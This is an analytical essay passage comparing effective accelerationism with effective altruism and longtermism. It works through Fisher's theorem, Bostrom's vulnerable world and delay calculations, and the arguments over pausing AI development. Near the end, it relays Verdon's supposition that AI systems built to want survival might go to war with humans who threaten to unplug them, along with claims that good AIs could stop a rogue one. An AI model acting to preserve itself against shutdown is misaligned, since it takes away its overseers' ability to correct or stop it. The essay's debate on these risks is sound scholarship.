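Torres objects that even if England's hypothesis is correct and applies to economies, and the universe is biased towards civilisations that use more energy, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help bring them about. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that no set of facts about what is the case implies a conclusion about what ought to be without a premise about what is good or right.

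A reader's comment beneath the notes applies this to medicine. A doctor refuses to treat a woman with cancer, saying it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nutrients to the soil, and then lectures her on the nitrogen cycle. His account of the cycle may be correct, but it gives her no reason to forgo treatment. The comparison isn't quite fair to Beff and bayeslord, who want life to expand and could favour curing her for that reason. But their argument would then rely on the value of life rather than the will of the universe.

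*Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*, in the Jewish Review of Books, reports that England has also complained about the novelist Dan Brown, who put him in a book and, in England's view, misunderstood what England's research implies for religion.

Verdon gave Fridman several answers that bear on this problem, though neither man named it. In one, he compared thermodynamics to gravity, because people have to obey it whether or not they believe in it. Gravity limits what people can do, and anyone who ignores it will get hurt, but that gives them no reason to spend their lives moving downhill. They build stairs and aeroplanes without breaking any law of physics. In the same answer, Verdon said that the tendency he meant is only statistical and does not put humanity on "stiff rails". If so, people can resist the tendency and need a reason to follow it instead.

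He also appealed to self-interest. Societies can either join the acceleration or "get left behind", he said, and life has to grow or die. This avoids Hume's problem because it starts from people's existing desire to survive. But machines might outcompete humans, in which case the growth of civilisation would do nothing for humans, and telling them to support the winning side would be poor advice. Verdon expects people to merge with AI and share in the growth, but that forecast needs its own support.

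Verdon's most direct answer was to state the missing premise. The core thesis of e/acc, he said, is that thermodynamic adaptation produced us, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". This doesn't slip from facts to values, because he states the value openly. His reasons for it were partly gratitude, since the process brought us here, and partly a sense that it is beautiful. But the same process also produced smallpox, which people felt no duty to preserve.

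Effective altruists can't derive their values from facts either. They start from the premise that it is bad when someone suffers and good when someone's life goes well. Singer's drowning child example owes much of its force to this premise, which nearly everybody accepts before hearing any theory. Fewer people start out believing Verdon's premise that a physical process is good, and the physics can't make it more convincing. He would do better to start from conscious life, which he also values, and argue that it needs to grow to last. An effective altruist could accept that starting point and still dispute whether the fastest growth is also the safest.

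### Posthuman life

Beff and bayeslord also tried to separate e/acc from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", implying that transhumanists do have one. Beff described himself as a post-humanist. The founders thought consciousness would have to move into something other than flesh to reach the stars, and they likened attachment to the human form to the mistake of believing that the Sun goes round the Earth.

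The contrast does not hold for the longtermists they had in mind. In a passage Torres quotes, Ord warns that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Bostrom goes further and says that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature could itself be an existential catastrophe. Torres adds that most transhumanists have no attachment to biology either, and would welcome digital people. Verdon himself has approvingly called human–machine augmentation the "transhumanist path forward". Many effective altruists have no view on these questions.

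Bostrom and Ord disagree with Beff and bayeslord more about the conditions for welcoming posthumans than about what posthumans would be made of. Bostrom accepts machines replacing biology only if the machines are conscious, and he takes seriously the risk that they won't be. Ord objects to keeping humanity as it is *forever*, which leaves plenty of time to decide. Beff and bayeslord consider the risk of losing consciousness negligible and want to start work on moving it out of biology immediately. However, they don't call for replacing people. Verdon told Fridman that he expects augmented humans and entirely non-biological AI to exist side by side.

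Verdon disagrees with most transhumanists about death, which they tend to regard as a problem for medicine to solve. Asked whether he would like to be immortal, he said no. He favours longer lives, because people need more time to learn, but he thinks that people, companies and empires all have to die eventually to make room for something new. A king who never died would stop his country from adapting. Verdon linked this to the "dissipation" in dissipative adaptation, but there the word refers to heat, which people keep producing as long as they live. His real reason is that turnover is good for the system. Someone who starts from welfare would also count the harm each death does to the person who dies.

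## Who should steer: competing markets or deliberate control

Effective altruists and e/acc's founders also disagree about how good results come about. Effective altruists choose deliberately whom to help. Truthdig reports that Verdon's "emergent altruism" instead relies on putting economic power and agency "in the hands of the meek". In a 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon said that capitalism turns greed and self-interest into emergent altruism, because people and companies have to take account of others' interests to preserve themselves.

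This idea is much older than e/acc. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that people owe their dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker, not their kindness. Verdon keeps the word "altruism" from EA, but in his version nobody has to intend the good that results. A baker who sells bread for money isn't an altruist in the ordinary sense, but this is a weak objection for effective altruists to raise, because they also care more about results than motives.

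A stronger objection from effective altruists is that parents too poor to buy malaria nets have little influence in a market, and farmed chickens and people who aren't born yet have none. Verdon could answer that economic growth has done far more for the poor than charity has. An effective altruist could accept that and still give to people who haven't benefited from growth.

### The case against planners

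In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff and bayeslord argue that competition in "higher variance" markets finds and uses opportunities better than "top-down optimal control" does. They use "variance" to mean a wide spread of companies, products and policies. Optimal control is a term from engineering, where a controller measures a system, uses a model to predict what it will do next, and adjusts it towards a target, as an autopilot does with an aircraft.

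Beff and bayeslord think nobody can deliberately steer a civilisation. It is chaotic, so small errors in measurement grow into large errors in forecasts. Officials see only part of it, and reports lose detail each time someone passes them up the hierarchy. Even a state that watched everything would have to reduce what it saw to models simple enough for humans to understand. Anyone who corrupted the people at the top would control everything below them. They add that planners tend to make a society more uniform because that makes it easier to control, which leaves it less able to adapt when conditions change.

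Beff's example, in the 2023 audio chat transcribed on diyhpl.us, was COVID. China's leaders committed early to shutting everything down across the whole country. American states each chose their own policy, and Beff thought they had found the best trade-off much faster than China and with less economic damage, though he gave no figures. More than a million Americans had died of the disease by then, so his verdict depends on how heavily one weighs the economy against those deaths. But he is right that when states try different policies, a governor who has chosen badly can learn from what is working elsewhere.

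Most of these arguments resemble Hayek's case for markets, and they are strongest against someone who wants to run a whole economy and weaker against someone who wants to forbid one thing. A government can ban lead in paint without a model of civilisation, as long as it knows that lead is poisonous and who is selling it. The worry about corruption still applies to bans, because whoever enforces them could abuse that power.

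### Fisher's theorem

Beff and bayeslord also claim mathematical support for variance. They cite the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Fitness here is a growth factor, the number by which a group multiplies in each generation. Suppose an industry consists of two equally large groups of companies. One group stays the same size each year, so its growth factor is 1.0, and the other grows by 20%, so its factor is 1.2. The mean factor is 1.10. Each group is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.1², or 0.01, and the mean rises by 0.01 / 1.10, or about 0.009, to about 1.11 the next year. It rises because the faster group now makes up about 55% of the industry instead of 50%, even though no company has got better at its work.

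Now suppose the growth factors are 0.6 and 1.6. The mean is still 1.10, but the variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The mean rises by 0.25 / 1.10, or about 0.23, to about 1.33, and the faster group's share rises to 73%. The second industry has 25 times the variance of the first, so its mean rises 25 times as much in a year. Beff had this effect in mind when he told Andreessen that going fast means embracing variance.

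The simple form is exact only if each type breeds true and keeps the same growth factor. In species that reproduce sexually, only additive genetic variance counts. This is roughly the part of the variance that comes from genes' separate effects, which parents reliably pass on. A tree that thrives because it stands in good soil adds to the variance in fitness, but its seedlings won't inherit that advantage. Fisher was also isolating the effect of natural selection while holding the environment fixed. Harmful mutations, a worse climate or stronger competitors can lower fitness at the same time, so a population can go extinct even while the theorem holds.

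Beff and bayeslord mention none of these conditions and apply the theorem to "any collection of organisms", in which they include companies. A company that had a lucky year is like the tree in good soil. Companies can also copy a rival or change their plans without going out of business, so they may adapt faster than the formula predicts. The founders make a sensible point that a varied economy copes better with surprises, but it doesn't come from the theorem, which assumes that conditions stay the same.

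Fitness also measures only growth. A company that grows by dumping waste in a river is fitter than a cleaner rival with higher costs, and selection will favour it unless someone makes it pay for the damage. To get from Fisher's theorem to emergent altruism, Verdon would have to show that the fastest-growing companies do the most good.

Another difficulty is that selection uses up the variance it depends on. In the industry with factors of 0.6 and 1.6, the faster group has more than 99% of the business after five years, and the variance has fallen by about 97%. New variety has to come from other sources, such as new companies, published designs, or laws that stop a winner from shutting out its rivals. Verdon wants variety in AI. He told Hsu that the greatest danger was one company or country having far more capable AI than everyone else, and he supports open-source AI, which anyone can copy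 and modify, as a way to spread AI more widely. But Fisher's theorem gives no reason to expect that competition alone will prevent such a gap.

### When nobody survives

Selection works through the companies that survive, so it can cope with terrible failures as long as the companies that fail don't bring down others. If half the companies in an industry had a growth factor of 0 and the other half 2.2, half the industry would disappear in a year, and the mean growth factor would double from 1.1 to 2.2 because only the growing companies would remain.

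If one company's failure also destroys all the others, every growth factor is 0, so the mean and the variance are 0 too. The formula then divides 0 by 0 and gives no answer, because no company is left whose share could grow.

Adding competitors makes such a failure more likely. If each of 100 companies independently had a 1% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Bostrom points out more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that when many actors can each take a step alone, the probability that someone takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. He also notes that evolution sometimes leads species into dead ends. A species may adapt so closely to a narrow niche that it can no longer live anywhere else, and it dies out when the niche disappears.

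Hsu suggested to Verdon that people who fear AI would gladly accept as much variance as possible if they could first minimize the risk of disaster for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because breakthroughs and disasters come from the same extremes of the distribution.

That is often true of investing, where someone who backs only safe companies will miss the few that make fortunes, but it isn't true in general. In the industry with factors of 0.6 and 1.6, suppose a rule prevents the worst mistakes, raising the lower factor to 1.0 without affecting the higher one. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but the mean after a year of selection rises from about 1.33 to 1.37. Bostrom gives the real case of using lasers to enrich uranium. Better methods might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but they would also make it easier to produce material for bombs, so he thinks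 it sensible to discourage the research.

Verdon accepts a limit on selection when the losers are countries. He told Hsu on Manifold that companies with bad cultures die out, but that putting countries through the same process would be devastating for their people. In a footnote to the 2022 notes, Beff and bayeslord are more enthusiastic about such competition. They imagine an "archipelago" of network states, communities that form online and set their own rules, competing for members and capital until several good models emerge. The two positions are compatible if people can easily leave a failing state for a better one. But nobody could escape a failure that affected the whole world, and Fisher's theorem can't settle whether AI could cause one.

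### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the paper that had alarmed bayeslord, is about failures of this kind. Bayeslord admitted to paraphrasing it very loosely as a plan to "impose a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government". A panopticon is a prison in which the guards can watch every inmate.

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people worldwide.

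His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone strongly opposes;
- the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake;
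- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

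If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, Nick Bostrom argues, general protection against "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. In his example of what the policing might involve, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to computers, and officers at "patriot monitoring stations" investigate whatever looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. The names suggest he didn't expect readers to find the idea attractive.

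Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system. He says he offers no judgment on whether more surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall, because he has left out most of the arguments against them. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as running background checks in some biology laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA. He also wants people to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones.

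He even anticipates much of what Beff and bayeslord later said against central control. Surveillance, he says, could help despots suppress rebellions. A world government would create a single point of failure, and if the wrong people captured it, they might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. The founders made the same case for variance three years later.

Bayeslord had some reason for alarm, however. Bostrom thinks a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning, so a surveillance system might have to exist beforehand. He suggests that people could build one and keep it on standby, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He also writes that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would in theory be sufficient. Bayeslord took these measures as a programme,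 although Bostrom meant them as answers to a danger that may not exist. Someone who thought the danger likely might well treat them as a programme too.

Some critics reject Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis itself. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears. Hanson also discussed the dangers of relying too much on governance.

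Bostrom's other examples are harder for Verdon to answer, because nobody in them wants to cause harm. In one, an action saves each person who takes it a small fraction of their income, but civilisation collapses if half the world's population takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. Here self-interest leads to disaster instead of emergent altruism. In another, several developers are racing to build superintelligent AI, and the leader has to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to someone who will take bigger risks. Verdon relies on competition to keep powerful organisations in check, but in this race competition makes the leader reckless.

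### Is effective altruism the planner?

In the 2023 audio chat, Andreessen described a "priestly class" of intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford who work out the best path for civilisation and then impose it on everyone else. He compared them to communists. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that effective altruists "have real power", that they influenced the government and most AI organisations, and that they were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI".

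Central planning is a poor description of effective altruism as a whole. The movement has no authority that can give its members orders. Many of them pledge 10% of their income through Giving What We Can and then decide for themselves where it goes. Charities compete for their donations by showing how much good they can do with each dollar. Unlike a Soviet factory manager, who had to follow the plan, a donor who thinks GiveWell's researchers have made a mistake can give to someone else.

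EA's expertise and money are more centralised. In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott study how effective altruists categorise, rank and measure causes, and argue that claims to technical expertise are central to how they understand and justify their giving. If thousands of donors follow the same few analysts, one error in a spreadsheet can misdirect all of them. Most of EA's money also came from two sources, and more than a third of the total was lost when FTX collapsed. Beff and bayeslord warn about this kind of failure, in which trouble at the top spreads to everything below. But FTX was a private company in a competitive market, so its collapse doesn't support the case for markets either.

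The claim about OpenAI was out of date by the time Fridman published the interview in late December 2023. Truthdig had already reported that several board members, whom the press had associated with EA, lost their seats after dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. They had real power for a few days, but couldn't uphold their decision against opposition from the company's staff and investors. The affair also raised doubts among people close to EA. *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future* quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety, questioning whether companies should be run on EA's philosophy.

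The founders' description fits some advocates of AI safety better. Torres writes that longtermists want governments to regulate projects that aim to build AGI, and The New Atlantis recalls that Yudkowsky called for worldwide limits on AI that states could enforce with airstrikes on rogue data centres. That would require a lot of central power. Hsu and Verdon argued that any serious attempt to control AI leads to world government, because a single country that refused to join could race ahead. But partial control can still help. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and this happened without a world government.

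People who want strict rules for AI often want few rules for anything else. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, described himself as basically e/acc about everything except attempts to build human-level AI. Torres thinks many longtermists likewise oppose regulation in general but make an exception for AGI and a few other advanced technologies. If so, they agree with e/acc's founders that markets usually do better than planners, but disagree about whether this applies to AI.

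Verdon's view has also changed since 2022. He told Hsu that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. He argued that since little information reaches the people at the top, they should send few instructions down, much as the US Federal Reserve steers the economy by setting one interest rate. He accepted that some AI regulation might have a place, but thought that none of the current proposals had the right scope and that it was best to have no regulation for now. By his own standard, a cap on the computing power that a company may use to train a model should be among the less objectionable rules because it is also a single number, although inspectors would have to visit data centres to enforce it.

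## Which risk counts most: AI or delay

A rule that made AI companies wait would also delay any good their systems could do, and e/acc's founders consider this delay the greater danger. In passages that Truthdig quotes, Verdon writes that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth" and that "deceleration is the real killer".

### Stagnation as an existential risk

Verdon kept the longtermists' idea of a threat to the whole future. He writes that e/acc aims to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole". But he fears that people will build powerful AI too late or never, while AI safety researchers fear that people will build it before they know how to control it.

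Verdon explained this to Steve Hsu on Manifold by imagining two versions of Earth. In one, people keep accelerating, and their descendants live long lives, settle Mars and can protect themselves from asteroids. In the other, a world government takes control of AI and holds back progress. Its citizens convince themselves they needn't think about asteroids, and then an asteroid wipes them out. Verdon said he would rather die than let the second world happen. Beff and bayeslord had made a similar point in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, calling the wish to keep civilisation in a "static equilibrium" a "recipe for catastrophic failure".

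Although the risk of an asteroid impact is a good reason not to give up inventing things forever, it is a poor reason to reject a ten-year pause. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly every 100 million years, so the chance of such an impact in any given decade is about one in 10 million. People could also keep building telescopes and rockets while pausing only AI, and NASA deflected a small asteroid in 2022 without superintelligence.

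Longtermists fear stagnation too. Truthdig quotes MacAskill as writing that it "could increase the risks of extinction and permanent collapse". For example, people might learn to make deadly viruses cheaply and then stop inventing before they had good defences, leaving them in danger for as long as the halt lasted. A permanent halt would be an existential catastrophe by the longtermists' own definition, as would a world government that nobody could ever remove. MacAskill suggests that AGI might help prevent stagnation by doing the work of human researchers.

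Verdon and MacAskill agree about permanent stagnation but disagree about a slowdown of a few years, which matters much less unless it is likely to become permanent.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The best-known statement of the case against delay is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). In this roughly 5,000-word list of beliefs, he writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die". He ends with a list of "patron saints", which starts with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord and includes Nick Land further down. Andreessen borrows Land's idea of a techno-capital machine but, unlike Land, insists that it "works for us".

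Andreessen believes AI could prevent many common kinds of death, including those from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". 404 Media took him to mean that impeding AI in any way is murder.

Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He lists "existential risk" first among its names, which also include "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also names stagnation, central planning, the Precautionary Principle and "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation" as enemies. Verdon had wanted to reduce existential risk, as he understood it, but Andreessen treats the phrase as propaganda.

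Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) says Andreessen would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped after the passage on saving lives. Fortune called the manifesto partly a "tirade" against collectivism, institutions and risk management. Axios is too generous, because the passage describes lives that AI might save but doesn't estimate how many deaths it might cause, so it can't show which number is larger.

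Andreessen, like Singer with the drowning child, holds people responsible for deaths they could have prevented. But his word "murder" is harsher than Singer's language and doesn't fit, because a regulator who delays a drug for fear of side effects doesn't want patients to die. He is still right that deaths from delay are as bad as any others, even though nobody can say who the victims are. The same reasoning applies to haste, since deaths caused by a system that a company released without testing were also preventable.

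The harm from delay also depends on which AI people slow down. A limit on training the largest general-purpose models wouldn't necessarily stop a hospital from using software to read scans. Andreessen could reply that the largest models may find cures that narrower software can't, but then estimating the deaths from delay requires forecasting what those models will achieve.

Andreessen's other main example is nuclear power. He blames the Precautionary Principle for the failure to build reactors on a large scale, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. The principle is roughly the rule that people should not do something risky until they have good evidence that it is safe. An effective altruist could agree with him. Coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do for the same amount of electricity, and a reactor accident can't end the human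 race, so comparing expected deaths favours building reactors. Longtermists usually argue for caution about AI by making the same kind of comparison, not by appealing to the Precautionary Principle.

### Bostrom's calculation

E/acc's founders also debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen, in a discussion with a chapter titled "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside". "Doomerism" is e/acc's word for expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. The "opportunity cost" is the benefits people give up by not having AI sooner.

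Nick Bostrom had estimated the loss from delay two decades earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which points out that stars are burning away energy that could support happy lives. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has 10^13 stars, and supposes that 10^10 people could live around each, or 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, then each century of delay loses 10^23 potential lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If people could exist as computer simulations, the figure would be about 10^29 per second.

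Bostrom admits that this looks like an argument for "the greatest possible urgency" in developing technology, which resembles e/acc's position. But he adds that extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would prevent only the earliest ones.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that a good future would last T years, that every year of it would be equally valuable, and that developing AI now has a probability r of destroying it. The expected number of good years is then (1 − r) × T. If people wait d years, they lose d years of that future, but their safety research cuts the risk by some amount c. The expected number becomes (1 − r + c) × (T − d). Waiting is better if

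c > (1 − r) × d / (T − d)

When r is small and T is much longer than d, this is almost the same as

c > d / T

For a ten-year delay and a future of a billion years, d / T is 10 / 1,000,000,000, or one in 100 million. Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that. A reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. Bostrom uses the same example but says over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. He concludes that utilitarians should simply "Minimize existential risk!"

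The result depends heavily on T, the time humanity would otherwise last. If humanity would die out in 10,000 years anyway, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. The result also depends on counting distant years in full. If people care 3% less about each successive year, benefits that begin ten years later are worth about 26% less, so a delay would have to cut the risk by much more. Bostrom notes that a weaker preference for the present wouldn't change his conclusion. If people cared only a millionth less about each successive year, the cut would still only have to exceed about one in 100,000.

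Bostrom's argument, however, works for any good that adds up over time, including energy use as well as happiness. If Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much energy as possible over the next billion years, ten years is just as small a part of the total. He can avoid Bostrom's conclusion by denying that AI could end the growth, since machines that replaced humans would still capture energy. By that measure, much of what AI safety researchers fear would not count as losing the future.

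The calculation also leaves out any danger that comes from waiting. Asteroids add about one 10-millionth of the future to the expected loss from a ten-year delay, which is ten times the loss of the decade itself but still very little. A permanent ban is a far more serious danger. If a ten-year pause had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss would be about one percentage point of the whole future, or a million times the loss of the ten years. Verdon could use this argument well, since it shows that a longtermist could have a reason to oppose a pause, but he would need evidence that bans tend to last. Andreessen's example of nuclear power helps a little, since President Nixon's 1973 plan for 1,000 American reactors by 2000 came to nothing. But even fifty lost years would be only one 20-millionth of a billion-year future.

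### If only people now alive count

Many people don't think they owe anything to people who may never exist. Bostrom considered this view in 2003 and concluded that it makes speed much more important, because people alive now may live long enough to benefit only if progress is fast.

Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so about 600 million, or 7.5% of everyone alive, would die during a ten-year delay. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if it cut the risk that AI kills everyone by at least about 7.5 percentage points.

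Someone who put the risk of AI killing everyone at 5% should want AI immediately, even if ten years of research would make it perfectly safe. Developing it now would kill 400 million people in expectation, whereas waiting would let 600 million die during those ten years. Someone who put the risk at 20% should wait if the research could bring it below about 13.5%.

The case against delay depends heavily on the assumption that AI would end all deaths. If AI prevented only road deaths, which number about 1.2 million a year, a ten-year delay would lead to about 12 million deaths, and a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

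| Who counts, and what AI would do | Cut in risk that justifies a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone in a billion-year future | 0.000001 percentage points |
| Everyone in a 10,000-year future | 0.1 percentage points |
| People now alive, if AI ends road deaths | 0.15 percentage points |
| People now alive, if AI ends all deaths | 7.5 percentage points |

The 7.5-point figure is also an average across people of very different ages. A healthy 25-year-old has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so they have little to gain from a rush. An 85-year-old, with roughly a 10% chance of dying each year, has about a 65% chance of dying within the decade.

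In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out in much more detail the case for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Doing nothing isn't safe, because about 170,000 people die every day.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never, and x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

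(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The limit is so high mostly because the calculation compares having AI with never having it. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

When people can wait for safety research, Bostrom finds that the best delay is

t = (1 / s) × ln( p × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁) )

Here p is the risk today, s is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

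| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays make sense when research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, even though there is still a 19% chance that everyone will die. At the same rate of progress, someone who counted a billion years of future people would wait about 170 years, until the risk was around one in 100 million.

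Bostrom finds that the best delays become somewhat longer when he allows for people's caution about risk, since most wouldn't bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best delays shorter, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has built AGI, since researchers could then study the actual system. He therefore suggests an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing before full deployment, often for a few months or years.

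Andreessen and Verdon would presumably welcome the first half of that advice. Bostrom also shares some of their worries about pauses, which might drive research to less careful developers, require an oppressive system of enforcement or become permanent bans. But he hasn't taken back his 2003 conclusion, and he says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse what timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for later work that "might never get done".

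Andreessen can't easily rely on the figures for people now alive, because he also cares about people who don't exist yet. In the manifesto, he hopes that the population will grow to 50 billion or more and spread to other planets, which he calls the "ultimate payoff" of abundance. If those future lives are part of the reason to develop technology, their loss should also count when weighing the risk of a catastrophe. Even if he gave each future life much less weight than a present one, there could be so many of them that safety might still matter more than speed.

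### The founders on AI risk and safety research

The New Atlantis reports that e/acc founders Beff and bayeslord have both repeatedly supported efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord said he didn't want to see another tweet claiming otherwise, and added, "we think reliability engineering is valuable work". He also said he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

"Reliability engineering" usually means making sure that a product works as intended and doesn't break down. This covers a good deal of AI safety research, such as finding out when a model gives false answers. It fits less well with the fear that a system might very reliably pursue a goal its designers never intended. Bayeslord could therefore support reliability engineering without believing that AI might kill everyone.

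Truthdig quotes Verdon as giving an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". If only people now alive count and AI would end all deaths, a near-zero risk is low enough to reject a delay. Even a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths, compared with 600 million from waiting ten years. But if people living over the next billion years also count, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.05% would justify a delay of 500,000 years. To rule out even a ten-year delay, Verdon would then have to be sure that the risk was below about one in 100 million, and nobody can be that sure about machines that don't exist yet. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how high the risk is, but how low it must be to reject a delay depends on whose lives count.

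On Manifold, Verdon argued that people who fear AI imagine it as a greedy, suspicious human. He said current systems have little or no interest in their own survival. They start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. He conceded that people could build machines that did want to survive, and thought that humans who threatened to unplug them or bomb their data centres might then provoke a war. That risk is a reason to be careful about building such machines as well as a reason not to threaten them.

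He also told Hsu that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely. He called this "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for ideas that help to make themselves real. He compared these people to scientists who study how viruses might become more dangerous and then let one escape from the laboratory. Research into dangers can create new ones, and AI safety researchers who build harmful systems to study them should take the point seriously. But engineers have also made flying much safer by obsessing over crashes. And if worrying about a catastrophe can help to cause it, the catastrophe must be possible, which is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero.

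According to Truthdig, other accelerationists say that even if AGI is dangerous, the free market offers the best protection. They argue that if one system turns against people, a thousand good ones can stop it. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. This defense could work against an AI that steals money or breaks into computers, if the defenders are about as capable as the attacker and have time to react. It would work less well against one that released an infectious virus, because thousands of people might catch it before any defender noticed.

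Supporting reliability engineering also commits the founders to some delay, because testing takes time and so does fixing any serious fault it finds. The founders would let the company decide whether to fix a fault before release. The company has good reason to wait if a faulty product would drive away its customers. But if the fault could kill people all over the world, the company would bear only a tiny part of the harm, so it would have too little reason to wait, even counting only the harm to people alive today.

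## Doomers and decels: how e/acc describes its opponents

E/acc's supporters have several names for people who would rather wait for AI. "Doomer", "decel" and "hall monitor" all came up repeatedly in the founders' 2023 audio chat with Andreessen. The speakers paired each name with a theory about why anyone would want progress to slow down.

### The labels

A doomer is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. The word is older than e/acc, and in the 2000s people used it for those who thought oil would run out and civilisation would collapse. Calling someone a doomer suggests that their belief comes from fear instead of evidence. In the chat, which survives in an unofficial transcript on diyhpl.us, Andreessen gave a biological explanation for this fear. He thought that because early humans depended on their group and any change could kill them, evolution had left people with a "fear circuit"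 but no equivalent circuit for optimism.

Verdon still attributes his opponents' views to anxiety. On Manifold in July 2026, Hsu asked him what he says at parties to people who worry that AI will kill everyone. He joked that he first asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. He then imagined a water bottle at the edge of the table, near the cameras. An anxious person, he said, can't bear not knowing what will happen to the bottle, and so acts. He thinks doomers treat the future the same way.

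But almost anyone would move the bottle, because moving it is easy and a spill could ruin the cameras. Whether to act depends on the downsides of acting and the risks of not acting, however nervous the person is. Verdon believes slowing AI would have major downsides, but that is a separate argument, and he would need it even if all his opponents were calm.

"Decel" is short for decelerationist and means someone who wants to slow technology. Beff also used the word "doomercel", which takes its ending from "incel", an insult for lonely and resentful men. The same echo probably makes "decel" sound more contemptuous. Beff thought decels wanted control. He argued that fast change is hard to predict, so anyone who wants to control a society has to slow it down first, and he concluded that slowing down and seeking control "are the same goal". In his account, decels build nothing and want the pie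 to stay small so they can decide how to slice it.

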